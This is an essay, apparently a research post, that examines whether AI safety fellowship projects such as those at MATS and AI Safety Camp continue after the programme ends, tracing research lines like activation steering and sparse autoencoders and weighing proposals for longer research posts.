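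A grant at least shows that somebody thought a project or a person worth more time. MATS reported a similar judgement for its winter 2023–24 programme, where fellows scored an average of 8.1 on a scale where 10 meant a very strong belief that the fellow should receive support to continue their research. If most fellows deserved to continue, it would be harder to attribute a low rate of continuation to bad ideas alone. But people are generous with such scores, and a fellow can deserve support even if their current question isn't worth pursuing further.

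### New fellows, old project

New MATS fellows continued an earlier fellow's research line without being in touch with that person. If asked at the time, the earlier fellow might well have said the line had lapsed. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, but they would make a survey of fellows understate how often research lines continue.

The case also shows how a research line can continue wastefully. Fellows in a twelve-week programme with seven weeks for experiments would lose nearly half of that research time if they spent three weeks on questions that somebody else could have answered.

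MATS thought its research managers could introduce new fellows to earlier ones when the same manager had looked after both projects, but that doing so across whole cohorts would be difficult. It considered tracking current and past projects in more detail, and expected mentors to point fellows to relevant work. A searchable list of past projects, with a contact for each, would help connect fellows with earlier work, and would also be the starting point for studying whether projects continue after the fellowship.

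### Activation steering

The research lines traced below are fairly well known because they lasted, so their histories can show how a line survives but not how often lines do. MATS says it has trained over 527 researchers. If they worked on 250 projects between them, the five MATS lines covered here make up 2% of the total, and the other 98% may or may not have lasted.

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. In the original version, a researcher gives the model the word "Love" and records its activations at one layer, which are the numbers that layer passes to the next. She then records the activations for "Hate" and subtracts them from those for "Love" to get a steering vector. She adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer while the model processes another text. GPT-2-XL would normally continue "I hate you because" with an insult,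 but it produced a compliment when the vector was added.

The method grew out of research on a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. Alex Turner's MATS team, which included Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and Monte MacDiarmid, studied the network in the winter of 2022–23. When they subtracted a "cheese vector" from its activations, the network mostly ignored the cheese. They then tried the idea on language models and posted the results in May 2023. That August, in *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) noted that others had already steered models with vectors found through training. They added a way to get a vector directly from ordinary text.

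Nina Panickssery, then publishing as Nina Rimsky, took up the method that summer in a different MATS stream, under Evan Hubinger. In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, she looked for a vector that controls sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The vector also changed how well the model did on a test of common misconceptions. In a second post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, she repeated the work on a chat assistant and thanked Turner for his ideas.

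Turner and Hubinger both co-authored the paper that followed, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, with Rimsky, Gabrieli and others. The paper averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples instead of using a single pair. Turner wrote in January 2024 that the technique generalised better than finetuning and required no extra compute when running a model. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award that year at ACL, a large conference on language technology.

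Other researchers then tested and changed the method. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reports that steering works much better on some inputs than on others, and that for several concepts it fails after reasonable changes to the prompt. This counts as continuation as much as a success would, because the study builds on the earlier method and corrects what people believed about it. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, another MATS project, describes a version with fewer side effects. By 2026, Anthropic used steering in a small part of the safety tests it publishes with its models.

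Panickssery now works at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and collaborates with safety researchers through fellowships. Her fellowship research line continues and no longer depends on her, though someone who surveyed her about her main job could easily conclude that it had ended.

Steering research may not depend on Turner either. MATS's *Team Shard*, the page that advertises his stream, calls steering vectors "a small research subfield of their own". Turner has mentored at MATS up to at least its ninth programme, but his stream has moved on to other topics. The posts tagged *mats program* on his website go from steering in 2023 and 2024 to gradient routing in December 2024 and to unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, in June 2025.

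### Lines that became organisations

Jesse Hoogland was at MATS in the same winter as Turner's maze team, in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. He became interested there in how AI systems develop during training. He later helped organise two conferences, one on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how the geometry of a learning problem shapes what a model learns. The conferences led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability, and Hoogland now directs Timaeus, an organisation that works on it.

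One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey said that two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. This line of research has since drawn in people from elsewhere, such as a fellow in PIBBSS's 2024 programme who moved into developmental interpretability.

Timaeus is a success for MATS, but it is an odd example of a research line continuing after a fellowship. Hoogland's interest began during the fellowship, but the mathematics is older and his stream was about deception. Researchers who started from the symposium projects might record his as lapsed and miss Timaeus, unless they also asked fellows what else they had started.

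Two programmes contributed to Apollo Research. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, was also in Hubinger's stream that winter. He has said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because it let the future founders get to know one another and see each other's research before they committed to anything. MATS helped Apollo more by bringing its founders together than by starting its research line, since the work Hobbhahn published at the time was about other questions in interpretability and machine learning.

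The link from AI Safety Camp to Apollo is closer to a research line. Lucius Bushnaq, the participant with the $125,000 grant, worked on a project at the sixth camp and later joined Apollo. He wrote that his camp research still influenced Apollo's work, and that Apollo's interpretability agenda was partly related to ideas he had developed at the camp. At least five camp alumni worked at Apollo by then, including two co-founders.

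Bushnaq was well placed to know where his ideas came from. But "influence" is a vague word, and he used it in a sympathetic reply to a funding request for the camp. He also wrote the reply before Arb's assessment came out in 2024, so it doesn't show that Apollo still uses those ideas in 2026.

Arb also described AI Standards Lab as a direct result of work done at the camp, but gave no details of what the lab had kept from the original project.

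### Sparse autoencoders and honest predictions

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to understand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the model's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three others published this result in September 2023, and MATS presents it as research by its fellows.

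Joseph Bloom joined MATS a few months later, in Neel Nanda's stream. He wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with sparse autoencoders, and later mentored a LASR Labs team that published a paper on them. He now leads a team on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. The MATS project on steering vectors with fewer side effects also relies on sparse autoencoders, so by then researchers were combining the two lines.

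These projects share a method, but that doesn't prove each grew out of the one before. Bloom could have learned about sparse autoencoders from Nanda or from other researchers. Still, software like Bloom's makes it much easier for a stranger to continue the work, because they can start by running an experiment instead of spending three weeks coding.

Johannes Treutlein's research line is shorter. He worked with Hubinger at MATS in summer 2022 and co-authored a long paper on the risks of AI systems that mainly make predictions. A prediction can change the event it is about. If a trusted system forecasts a bank failure, customers may withdraw their money and cause one. In 2023, Treutlein published a follow-up conference paper on how to reward such a system for honest forecasts. He then started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on stress-testing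 alignment methods.

His fellowship therefore led to at least one real follow-up study. It isn't clear whether anyone has taken the question further since then.

### Projects that stopped

The LessWrong user jacob g w was a fellow in Turner's stream in summer 2024. He noticed that a model can have hundreds of steering vectors that all make it write code, even though they point in completely different directions. That July he published *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*. He wrote that he didn't currently have the bandwidth to investigate much further, so he was posting what he had, along with the code.

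He cited a lack of time and did not suggest that the idea had failed. Over the next few months he helped develop gradient routing, a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. The team published it in December. Eleven days later, the stream's website listed a follow-up in which he used the method to build a more interpretable autoencoder.

So the same fellow dropped one question, on steering vectors, and carried another, on gradient routing, at least one step further within six months. An account that mentioned only one of them would support either the critics or the programme. The steering project itself built on an earlier fellow's work in the stream, a method for finding steering vectors automatically. That method had its own follow-up in December, so the research line continued even though this branch of it stopped.

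Another branch of the steering line ended at Google DeepMind, outside any fellowship. Turner and a colleague had trained steering vectors that raised the Gemini models' scores on a test of truthfulness by more than 10%. After Google updated the models, careful prompting worked much better, and the vectors could no longer beat it. The researchers ended the project and published the negative result, leaving a clearer record than most fellows who stop. Anyone with a similar idea can now see what they would have to beat.

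Thomas Larsen did two MATS programmes and then continued his research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and now works on forecasting at the AI Futures Project. His research line outlasted the fellowship, but he seems to have stopped pursuing it when he left the institute, though he still works in AI safety. MATS's profile of him doesn't include a reason for the move.

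For most fellowship projects that have produced nothing further, nobody has said whether work continues, and that silence is weak evidence of failure. In the *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the organiser says the fellowship had led to no papers yet because he thought it had no results yet. He contrasts it with camp and PIBBSS projects that do lead to papers, most of which he thought had an experiment at their core. Work on a theory project can continue for years before there is anything to publish, and it can also take years for anybody to say that a project has ended.

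### What carried the lines on

| Research line | Beginning | What carried it on | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Turner's MATS stream, winter 2022–23 | The mentor, a fellow in another stream, then outside researchers | Some use in Anthropic's safety tests, 2026 |
| Gradient routing | Turner's stream, summer 2024 | The same mentor and team | Follow-up study, December 2024 |
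| Developmental interpretability | Hoogland's time at MATS, winter 2022–23 | Two conferences, then Timaeus | Timaeus's current research |
| Sparse autoencoders | MATS fellows' paper, 2023 | Software, other fellowships and a government institute | The UK institute's interpretability work |
| Bushnaq's camp project | Sixth AI Safety Camp | Grants, then Apollo Research | Some influence at Apollo, by 2024 |
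| Honest predictions | Treutlein at MATS, summer 2022 | The fellow | Conference paper, 2023 |

In four of the six cases, people other than the original team did much of the later work. Research is easiest for others to continue when it produces a method like activation steering, which anyone can try with two prompts and a little code. A half-finished theory would be much harder to continue.

A mentor who comes back every year can pass on code and results, and knows which experiments have failed. The mentor can also bring fellows into a research line that began before their programme. Anthropic's fellows, for example, studied cases where models give worse answers after reasoning for longer, as part of an effort on inverse scaling that had started years earlier at FAR.AI. But a line that continues through a mentor depends on what that mentor finds interesting.

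Founding an organisation is probably the best way to keep a research line going, because an organisation can hire people and raise money for years. Few fellows will found one, though. MATS uses the term "Connectors" for researchers who define new agendas, and says they often start organisations. According to The Cognitive Revolution, employers have mostly wanted "Iterators", who develop existing agendas through experiments. Most fellows who get a job will therefore join a line that somebody else began.

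Employers had mixed effects on whether these researchers continued their fellowship work. Larsen's employer let him continue for a while, and Bloom's pays him to work on closely related problems. At Anthropic, Panickssery moved to pretraining and Treutlein to another area of alignment.

A PhD should suit a long research line better than any of these, because it offers years of funding and rewards depth. Two respondents to MATS's 2024 survey were trying to continue their fellowship research in a PhD. But a third planned to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, and such offers will tempt other students with the right skills.

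None of the six lines clearly survived because of a PhD, but that may be mainly because lines continued in a PhD are harder to find. A new organisation appears on a programme's front page as soon as it is founded, while a student who spends four years on her fellowship question doesn't appear there until she has a result.

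## When dropping a research line is the right decision

Finally, the critics assume that lapsed research lines are a loss to the field. Defenders of short projects reply that most research ideas fail, so a field should drop most of what it starts. They say a project of a few months is a quick way to find out what to keep. They add that a fellow's first project may serve mainly to train her and to show whether research suits her.

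Dropping a line was clearly right in some cases, such as the Google DeepMind project on steering vectors, which careful prompting had outperformed. The decision to drop the work on vectors that made a model write code is harder to judge, because jacob g w stopped for lack of time. How often dropping a line is right depends on how many lapsed lines resemble the DeepMind case, and on how reliably a few months of work can show that an idea isn't worth pursuing further.

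### What a first project is for

In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner listed six purposes the camp might serve. It could teach newcomers about alignment, give them something like a university class project, or let them test whether the work suits them. It could also bring together groups that stay in touch, help skilled people show employers what they can do, and produce useful research. Only the last directly requires good research, and even then a project can be useful without follow-up work.

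Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of the camp's participants and mentors. Before the interviews, he weighted the camp's purposes at about 35% showing ability to employers, 25% producing research and 15% learning. Afterwards, he changed the weights to 35% testing fit, 30% showing ability and 15% producing research. These are one person's impressions, and he didn't say how many people he interviewed, but the camp's programme coordinator replied that the new weights matched his own view of the first five camps.

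Everyone Steiner asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they could have been more ambitious. They wanted to make something they were proud of, and often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Some decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counted as a success. They found this out in about a hundred hours, whereas someone who starts a doctorate may take a year or more.

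Several other fellows finished excited about ideas that were mostly unrelated to their projects. If one of them dropped a project to pursue a better idea, the original research line ended for a good reason.

This defence works better for the camp than for MATS, because a paid full-time fellowship is an expensive way to learn whether someone likes research. The camp's coordinator also wanted it to do more than test fit, and expected research to account for about 35% of future in-person camps and testing fit for 15%. He thought people learn to contribute by seriously attempting rigorous research, so even training projects should be real research.

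The two parts of the defence also conflict, because a project can be excellent training but a poor test of the idea behind it. If a newcomer gets no result, the idea may be bad, or she may have made mistakes that an experienced researcher would have avoided. A mentor who sees her for an hour a week can't always tell which. At the camp, most mentors had even less time than that, and Steiner found that the participants made most of the project decisions themselves.

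### How much three months reveal

An invented example shows why the quality of the review matters. Suppose a field starts 120 projects, of which 12 merit years of work, and a reviewer decides after three months whether each should continue. An accurate reviewer keeps 80% of the 12 good projects and 20% of the other 108, while a less accurate one keeps 60% of the good projects and 40% of the others.

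Suppose also that each continued line takes one researcher two more years. Continuing all 120 would then take 270 researcher-years, including the first three months of each. The last column of the table shows how many good lines the field would keep under each approach if it spent those 270 researcher-years on as many projects as the approach allows.

| Approach | Lines that continue | Good lines among them | Good lines lost | Good lines from 270 researcher-years |
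|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 120 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Sharp review | 31 | about 10 | about 2 | 28 |
| Weak review | 50 | about 7 | about 5 | 15 |

The defenders are right if the review is sharp, because the field loses two good lines but saves enough time to find many others. If the review is weak, the field loses five good lines, nearly half of its total, and gains little. Even that gain assumes that the field has enough new ideas as good as the old ones. If one of the five lost lines was the only way to solve an important problem, a few extra lines elsewhere wouldn't make up for it.

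The sharp review ends 89 lines and the weak one ends 70, so counting only lapsed lines would make the field with the better review look worse. The critics can therefore be right that most lines lapse but wrong that this is a loss.

The example assumes that people act on the review's result, but a good review does little for the field if jobs and grants decide which lines continue. A fellow may stop because she has taken a job on another subject or can't get a grant. Suppose half of the lines that pass the sharp review end for such reasons. About 16 then continue, 5 of them good, and the field has lost 7 of its 12 good lines, more than under the weak review.

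A mistaken decision to stop needn't be final. If a second fellow spent three months on every line that the sharp review rejected, with the same odds, 50 lines would continue in total, as under the weak review, but 11 or 12 of them would be good. The real gain would be smaller, because the second fellow would need a usable account of the first attempt and might reject a good line for the same reasons as before.

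The figure of one good research line in ten is a guess. If 40 of the 120 lines merited years of work, even the sharp review would wrongly drop 8 of them.

To find out whether its reviews are sharp or weak, a programme would learn more from the projects it continued than from reviving some it rejected. Among 20 revived projects, there should be an average of about 0.5 good ones after a sharp review and between one and two after a weak one, so luck would easily hide the difference. Among 30 continued projects, about nine should be good after a sharp review and four after a weak one. Programmes could check this by asking experts, a few years later, which extended projects had been worth the extra time. They would still need some idea of how many projects were good at the start, because the same review would produce a higher share of good projects in a field with better ideas.

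### Research that a short test misjudges

A review may work well for one kind of research and badly for another. Suppose 8 of the 12 good lines are experiments that produce results quickly, and the other 4 are theoretical. If a review keeps 90% of the experiments but only 30% of the theory, it keeps a reasonable-looking 70% of the good lines overall, but almost 3 of the roughly 4 lines it loses are theoretical. A field that used this review for years would have little theory left, and its members might conclude that theory rarely works.

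Theory is difficult to judge early because partial progress often looks like no progress. A fellow may spend two months finding out why the obvious definitions fail and have nothing else to present. Steiner thought that a short, fixed programme also discourages people from starting such work, because conceptual research involves a lot of flailing around and takes an unpredictable amount of time. He thought such a programme suited projects that look more like engineering. He doubted that closer supervision would help much, since mentors' own ideas can be just as hard to schedule.

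The first version of a new method has to compete with tools that other people have spent years improving, so a short test can make the method look worse than it is. Activation steering began with a small maze-solving network, and a reviewer who cared about language models could reasonably have stopped the project there. A short test can also make a method look better than it is. Once activation steering worked on language models, its early results made it look more reliable than it proved to be in later tests.

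Other studies take time to produce an answer, such as whether people who use an AI assistant for a year stop checking its answers, or whether a safeguard built for one generation of models still works on the next. After three months, a reviewer can judge the study's design but not its results. Slow work in which many small failures may add up to something useful is hard to judge early for the same reason.

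Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an example in which adding people can't speed up some of the work. He supposed that alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time, while the other 100 consist of four pieces that each need 25 years of sequential work. Hiring thousands of people would get through the 900 years quickly but would not shorten the 25. A three-month project would cover 1% of one of the long pieces, so it would be a very poor guide to whether that piece would succeed. Soares called this a toy model. He thought the history of mathematics and physics showed a similar pattern, but he had no measurements to support the 100 years or the 25. If nearly all of alignment consists of shorter pieces, his example gives little reason to worry about short projects. It would also be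 hard to know in advance which pieces need long sequential work, and quick projects might be how people find out.

### What it costs to change topic

A fellow who drops a research line also has to start another one. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the disadvantage of switching for scientists in general. It covers 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, all by researchers with at least five publications. Each paper's "pivot size" measures how much the journals it cites differ from those its author cited over the previous three years, from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for an entirely new one.

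Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the fewer citations their new papers received. Papers closest to the author's earlier work received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and the most distant ones about 55% fewer. When researchers moved into another of 22 broad fields, their chance of writing a paper among the 5% most cited was about 40% lower. Distant work was also harder to publish. Among about a million preprints, nearly all of those closest to the author's earlier work were later published, but only two-thirds of the most distant were published within five years. The penalty for moving appeared across fields and career stages, and for work with and without funding.

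Scientists who change topic may differ from those who don't, so Hill and colleagues also studied researchers with an outside reason to move. When a journal retracts a paper, researchers who have been building on it may have to change direction. Hill and colleagues identified about 18,500 researchers who had cited such a paper at least twice before its retraction but hadn't co-written it. They compared this group with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected researchers moved further from their earlier work, and fewer of their papers became highly cited.

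This is probably the closest large study to the situation of a fellow whose idea has failed. It suggests that changing topic can hurt researchers even when they have a good reason to do it, but it doesn't show that the affected researchers should have kept their old topics. Unlike the comparison group, they no longer had sound work to build on, which may explain some of the decline. A fellow whose detector has failed has also lost the work she was building on, and continuing wouldn't restore it.

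The findings apply to newcomers only indirectly. Most fellows haven't published five papers, and many have no earlier research to compare their new work with. A physicist who joins an interpretability stream makes a large pivot by this measure. If she later swaps one interpretability question for another, she will still cite many of the same sources, so the switch would count as only a small pivot. The penalty is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of entering AI safety than about those of dropping a first project there.

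The measure may also be less reliable for this kind of research. Databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so computer scientists can appear to change direction when they haven't. Ten of the 153 fields in the study showed no penalty. The three largest of these ten were small branches of computer science, although larger branches of computer science did show the penalty. Citation databases also miss most of what alignment researchers publish on forums.

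Evidence about people at the start of their careers is more encouraging. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large research university between 2013 and 2023, and measured how far each applicant's earlier degree was from the programme's subject. Among those who enrolled, students who had changed subject took longer to graduate (at any given time, one who had not yet finished was 10.7% less likely to graduate), but their publication and citation counts were similar to those of other students.

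The main disadvantage for newcomers from another subject seems to be delay, after which they do about as well as anyone else. A twelve-week fellowship has much less room for delay than a doctorate. Admissions committees may also have accepted PhD students from distant subjects only if they were unusually strong. Fellowships select heavily too, which may make these students more comparable to fellows, but the average newcomer might do worse.

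Over a whole career, changing topics may even help. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) covers 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, and groups them by how widely they explored different fields. Those who explored most were more likely throughout their careers to write highly disruptive papers, meaning ones that later researchers cite instead of earlier work on the subject. The study also describes a tradeoff between productivity and sustained innovation. This is consistent with the pivot penalty, because a person can write several ignored papers in new fields and then one that changes how people think. But scientists who last 40 years are a select group, and the most original ones may find it easier to change fields, so their success isn't a good reason to tell a fellow with one unfinished project to change subject.

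She can also change part of the project instead of continuing exactly as before or starting again. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites earlier research which found that scientists most often make modest changes and keep part of what they were doing. A fellow who gives up on her deception detector could use the same code and models to study why it confused deception with long answers. She might need a week to read up on the new question instead of three. If she moved to AI policy, she would probably need all three weeks again, and most of her code would be no use.

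## Proposals for work lasting a year or more

If three months are enough to start on a question but rarely enough to settle it, an obvious remedy is to pay people for longer. Proposals range from two-year research posts to doctorates. A cheaper idea is to keep fellowships short and make it easier for the next person to take over the work.

### The MATS residency

In January 2026, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. MATS opened applications that August and will close them on 31 October. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, the program will take up to 30 residents a year. Each will receive an annual $155,000 to $285,000, plus benefits and computing with no preset limit.

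MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks. Bridge and Incubation each last 6 to 24 months. Bridge helps experienced professionals move into AI safety, and Incubation is for people founding a new research agenda or organisation. Anchor lasts one to two years and is for independent researchers with a long project, which makes it the closest to what the critics want. Anchor residents have a major review after twelve months, and MATS says it doesn't want a fixed writing schedule to disrupt their focus.

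This directly addresses the premise about questions, because a resident can choose one that takes two years to answer. It also helps with the premise about rewards, since she doesn't need a new paper every few months to apply for her next grant. But all residents have a progress review about every twelve weeks, which is the length of a whole fellowship. MATS presents the reviews as advice and says residents keep control of their direction, but it also uses them to decide what support and resources each resident needs next. A cautious resident might therefore still prefer work that looks good at each review.

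Incubation applicants must say what they will test in their first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. This is a sensible safeguard because people find it easier to name such evidence before they have committed to an idea. Like any review after a short period, it suits experiments better than theory.

The residency helps fellows less than its length suggests. MATS says Bridge is not for people who are new to research and Incubation is not for those who want to extend an existing agenda, so a fellow who hopes to continue her mentor's research line would have to apply to Anchor. MATS doesn't require Anchor applicants to have a PhD, peer-reviewed papers or previous experience in AI safety, but they do need evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem, and two referees who have supervised or evaluated their work. Someone who has finished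 a long extension might well have both, but even if all 30 places a year went to former fellows, they would be enough for only a quarter of the summer 2026 cohort.

Residents may also leave early for higher pay. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab earns around $350,000, more than the residency's highest salary.

### What a two-year post would replace

For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing over twelve weeks. Its call for applications lists up to $8,000 of computing a month for non-technical tracks, which comes to the same amount, and up to $16,000 a month for technical ones. The table below compares the fellowship with a two-year residency and assumes that residents use as much computing per month as fellows.

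| What the comparison includes | One 12-week fellowship | One two-year residency | Fellowships replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | $19,200 | $310,000–570,000 | 16–30 |
| Pay and computing at $8,000 a month | $43,200 | $502,000–762,000 | 12–18 |
| Pay and computing at $16,000 a month | $67,200 | $694,000–954,000 | 10–14 |

The computing figures are upper limits, and most fellows have spent far less than their budget, so the real number probably lies between the first row and the other two. The table leaves out fellows' housing, food and travel, and residents' benefits and relocation. If housing, food and travel came to $10,000 per fellow, the range in the first row would fall to 11–20. Staff and mentor time would lower it further if fellows need more help per week than residents do.

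In the earlier budget, a fellow in a twelve-week programme completes three rounds of experiments, so 12 to 18 fellowships produce 36 to 54. A resident who spends three weeks on orientation, eight on writing and seven on holiday has 86 weeks left, enough for 43 rounds. The total is about the same, but the resident can use all 43 rounds on one question, while each fellow stops after three unless she gets an extension.

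The field would lose the chance to train 12 to 18 people and test the same number of ideas. If one research line in ten merits years of work, as in the example used for reviews, those fellowships would turn up one or two such lines. Somebody would then need a long post to pursue them, so a funder who paid only for fellowships would keep finding promising lines that nobody had time to continue. Paying only for residencies would leave the funder with fewer tested ideas and fewer trained people to choose from.

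Many MATS fellows already get part of this time through extensions. MATS says that it accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for one in recent cohorts. A two-year post would be only 40 weeks longer than the 64 weeks a MATS fellow has in total with a twelve-month extension, but about 92 weeks longer than a programme with no extension.

### Funding people instead of projects

The commenter on Wentworth's post who had quit alignment research proposed that funders bet on individuals, modeled on Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs founders before they have a product. Funders would look for people who could make progress in an unusual direction given enough time, and would let them choose what to work on. Carey's proposal for grants of two to five years would fit well with this, because a researcher can't do much with that freedom in six months.

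Both proposals address the premise about rewards. Someone with three years of funding and no fixed project can spend the first year on something that fails without having to present it as a success in month nine.

Such grants still seem rare for individuals in AI safety. Alignment researchers may most often get long-term funding by joining an organisation that has a multi-year grant. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that he favoured grants that let senior researchers follow their own judgement, and praised Coefficient Giving for supporting a range of new directions. No public programme seems to give recent fellows several years of funding to work on any question they choose.

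The best evidence on this kind of funding comes from the life sciences. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity. At the time, the institute funded scientists for five years without tying the money to one project. It was lenient at the first renewal and gave those it dropped about two years to wind down. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasted three to five years, paid for a particular project, and simply ended if the scientist failed to renew it.

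The study compared about 70 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled the investigators', then compared how each group's work changed after the appointments. They estimated that the Howard Hughes programme raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the 1% most cited by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. This suggests that the investigators were taking more risks, because one would expect fewer such papers if the institute had merely picked better scientists.

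The study can't show which part of the programme mattered. The investigators had longer funding, more freedom and better feedback, but they also tended to have more money, and their new status may have attracted citations. The weighting can only account for differences that appear in a scientist's record, and the institute may have noticed promise that the record didn't show.

The findings also apply to fellows only loosely. The investigators were established scientists who ran their own laboratories, and the institute had years of their work to judge. A funder choosing among fellows would have a few months of work and a mentor's opinion. This lack of evidence is the main difficulty with funding people, because a poor choice is expensive and takes a long time to notice when a grant is meant to last for years without results. Funders would probably choose people they already knew, which would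 make it harder for outsiders to get funded.

The study also found that the investigators' research moved in new directions, so it doesn't show that long funding makes people stay with a question. Azoulay told MIT News that people need long horizons to branch out, and that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." This is encouraging for critics who want bolder research, but it should concern those who want fellows to continue what they started, because a fellow with five secure years might use them to move on from her first question.

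### A PhD that begins with a fellowship project

A fellow can also pursue her question through a doctorate, which the university or a research council often pays for. For an AI safety funder, this may be the cheapest way to keep someone on a research line for years.

Kidd thought that most of the prominent people who had defined new agendas in AI safety, such as Alex Turner, had spent a long time in science PhDs. His exceptions were Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, and Evan Hubinger. Neither has a PhD, but both had spent years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These are a few well-known successes, and people who found agendas may also be the sort who enjoy a PhD. Still, all of Kidd's examples had spent years immersed in research before their best-known work.

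The winter 2027 fellowship ends on 10 April 2027, and American universities usually take applications in December for the following autumn, so a fellow who applied after the programme would have to wait until autumn 2028 to start a PhD. A twelve-month extension would cover most of the wait. If the PhD took five years, she would finish in 2033, around Kidd's median date for AGI, though she could publish useful work long before then. Someone who takes leave from a PhD to do a fellowship avoids the wait.

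Her question also has to interest a supervisor. If nobody at the university works on anything close to it, she may have years for research but abandon her research line in the first month, when she joins her supervisor's project.

Access to the newest models is another problem, though how serious it is depends on the research. It matters much less to a doctoral student who studies how models answer questions, because she can pay to query commercial models. A student whose deception detector reads a model's activations has to examine the model's internals. She can develop the detector on models with published weights, but she usually can't look inside closed models, so only the company could check whether it works on them.

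Company programmes offer closer contact, but their terms often favour quick work. OpenAI gives its safety fellows mentors, computing and a stipend, and expects a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end. The MATS residency may be a compromise, since it lasts up to two years and may help residents work with state-of-the-art models. MATS asks Anchor applicants why they prefer a staff post to a PhD, so it evidently expects to compete with PhD programmes for them.

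### Longer posts for theoretical work

Long posts are most justified for theoretical work, because a short review is so likely to misjudge it. After running three-month fellowships, PIBBSS (now also known as PrincInt) announced an affiliate programme, writing that it saw potential in supporting longer and more sustained research. The programme started in January 2024 and paid affiliates a full-time salary for six months, which PIBBSS said it might extend to twelve or more.

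A year later, however, PIBBSS had only six affiliates. It estimated that an extra fellow cost about $30,000 for three months and an extra affiliate about $50,000 for six. An affiliate therefore cost less per month, and two years of one cost as much as six or seven fellowships. Yet PIBBSS said it would use small donations to add fellows before affiliates. It didn't explain why, and it already had some affiliates, so this doesn't mean it valued long posts less in general. But it thought a small donation would do more good in the short programme, even though it believed in sustained research.

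The affiliate programme may since have stopped growing. An unofficial, undated copy of PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* describes terms of 6 to 12 months at $6,000 to $10,000 a month but says PrincInt isn't actively enrolling anyone.

Most of the current openings in this area are short. The summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship in London lasted three months, and a new winter fellowship in Cape Town lasts about as long. Iliad's *Announcing* describes another three-month fellowship, run with PrincInt, for individual, mentored research on technical alignment. One way to get in is to do very well in Iliad's intensive course, which selects for ability in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Principia's *Research Fellow* advertised six-month posts in London for two or three people to work on the theory of how AI systems learn. The main exception is PrincInt, which advertised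 two-year postdoctoral posts on the mathematical foundations of interpretability with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto.

| Post | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship, London, 2026 | 3 months | $4,000 a month, with housing support |
| PIBBSS winter fellowship, Cape Town | about 3 months | $3,000 a month, with housing |
| Iliad fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | not given in the announcement |
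| Principia fellowship, 2026 | 6 months | $40,000–50,000 in total |
| PrincInt affiliate (not actively enrolling) | 6–12 months | $6,000–10,000 a month |
| Fields Institute postdoc | 2 years | 70,000–90,000 Canadian dollars a year |

A Fields postdoc costs at most 180,000 Canadian dollars in salary over two years, far less than the $310,000 that MATS would pay its lowest-paid resident. Theorists also need less computing, so long posts are cheapest for theoretical work, where they seem most useful.

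PIBBSS and Iliad also ran a residency in 2026, but it lasted only six weeks. PIBBSS hoped that participants would then find philanthropic money to start research groups or support other projects. The next funder would have to judge a theory after six weeks. Fellows had already asked for more help at that stage, and in its review of the 2024 summer fellowship, PIBBSS listed more structured support afterwards among the things it needed to improve.

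Funders of long theoretical work also need someone who can tell whether a researcher is stuck or about to succeed. Experienced mathematicians sometimes can, which is a reason to place such posts at an institute that has them. But they may also judge the work by how interesting the mathematics is, and interesting mathematics can be useless for making AI safe.

### Keeping the line while people change

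None of these proposals would help most fellows, because there will never be enough long posts for all of them. If most research lines lapse, the alternative is to accept that fellows leave after three months and try to keep their research going anyway.

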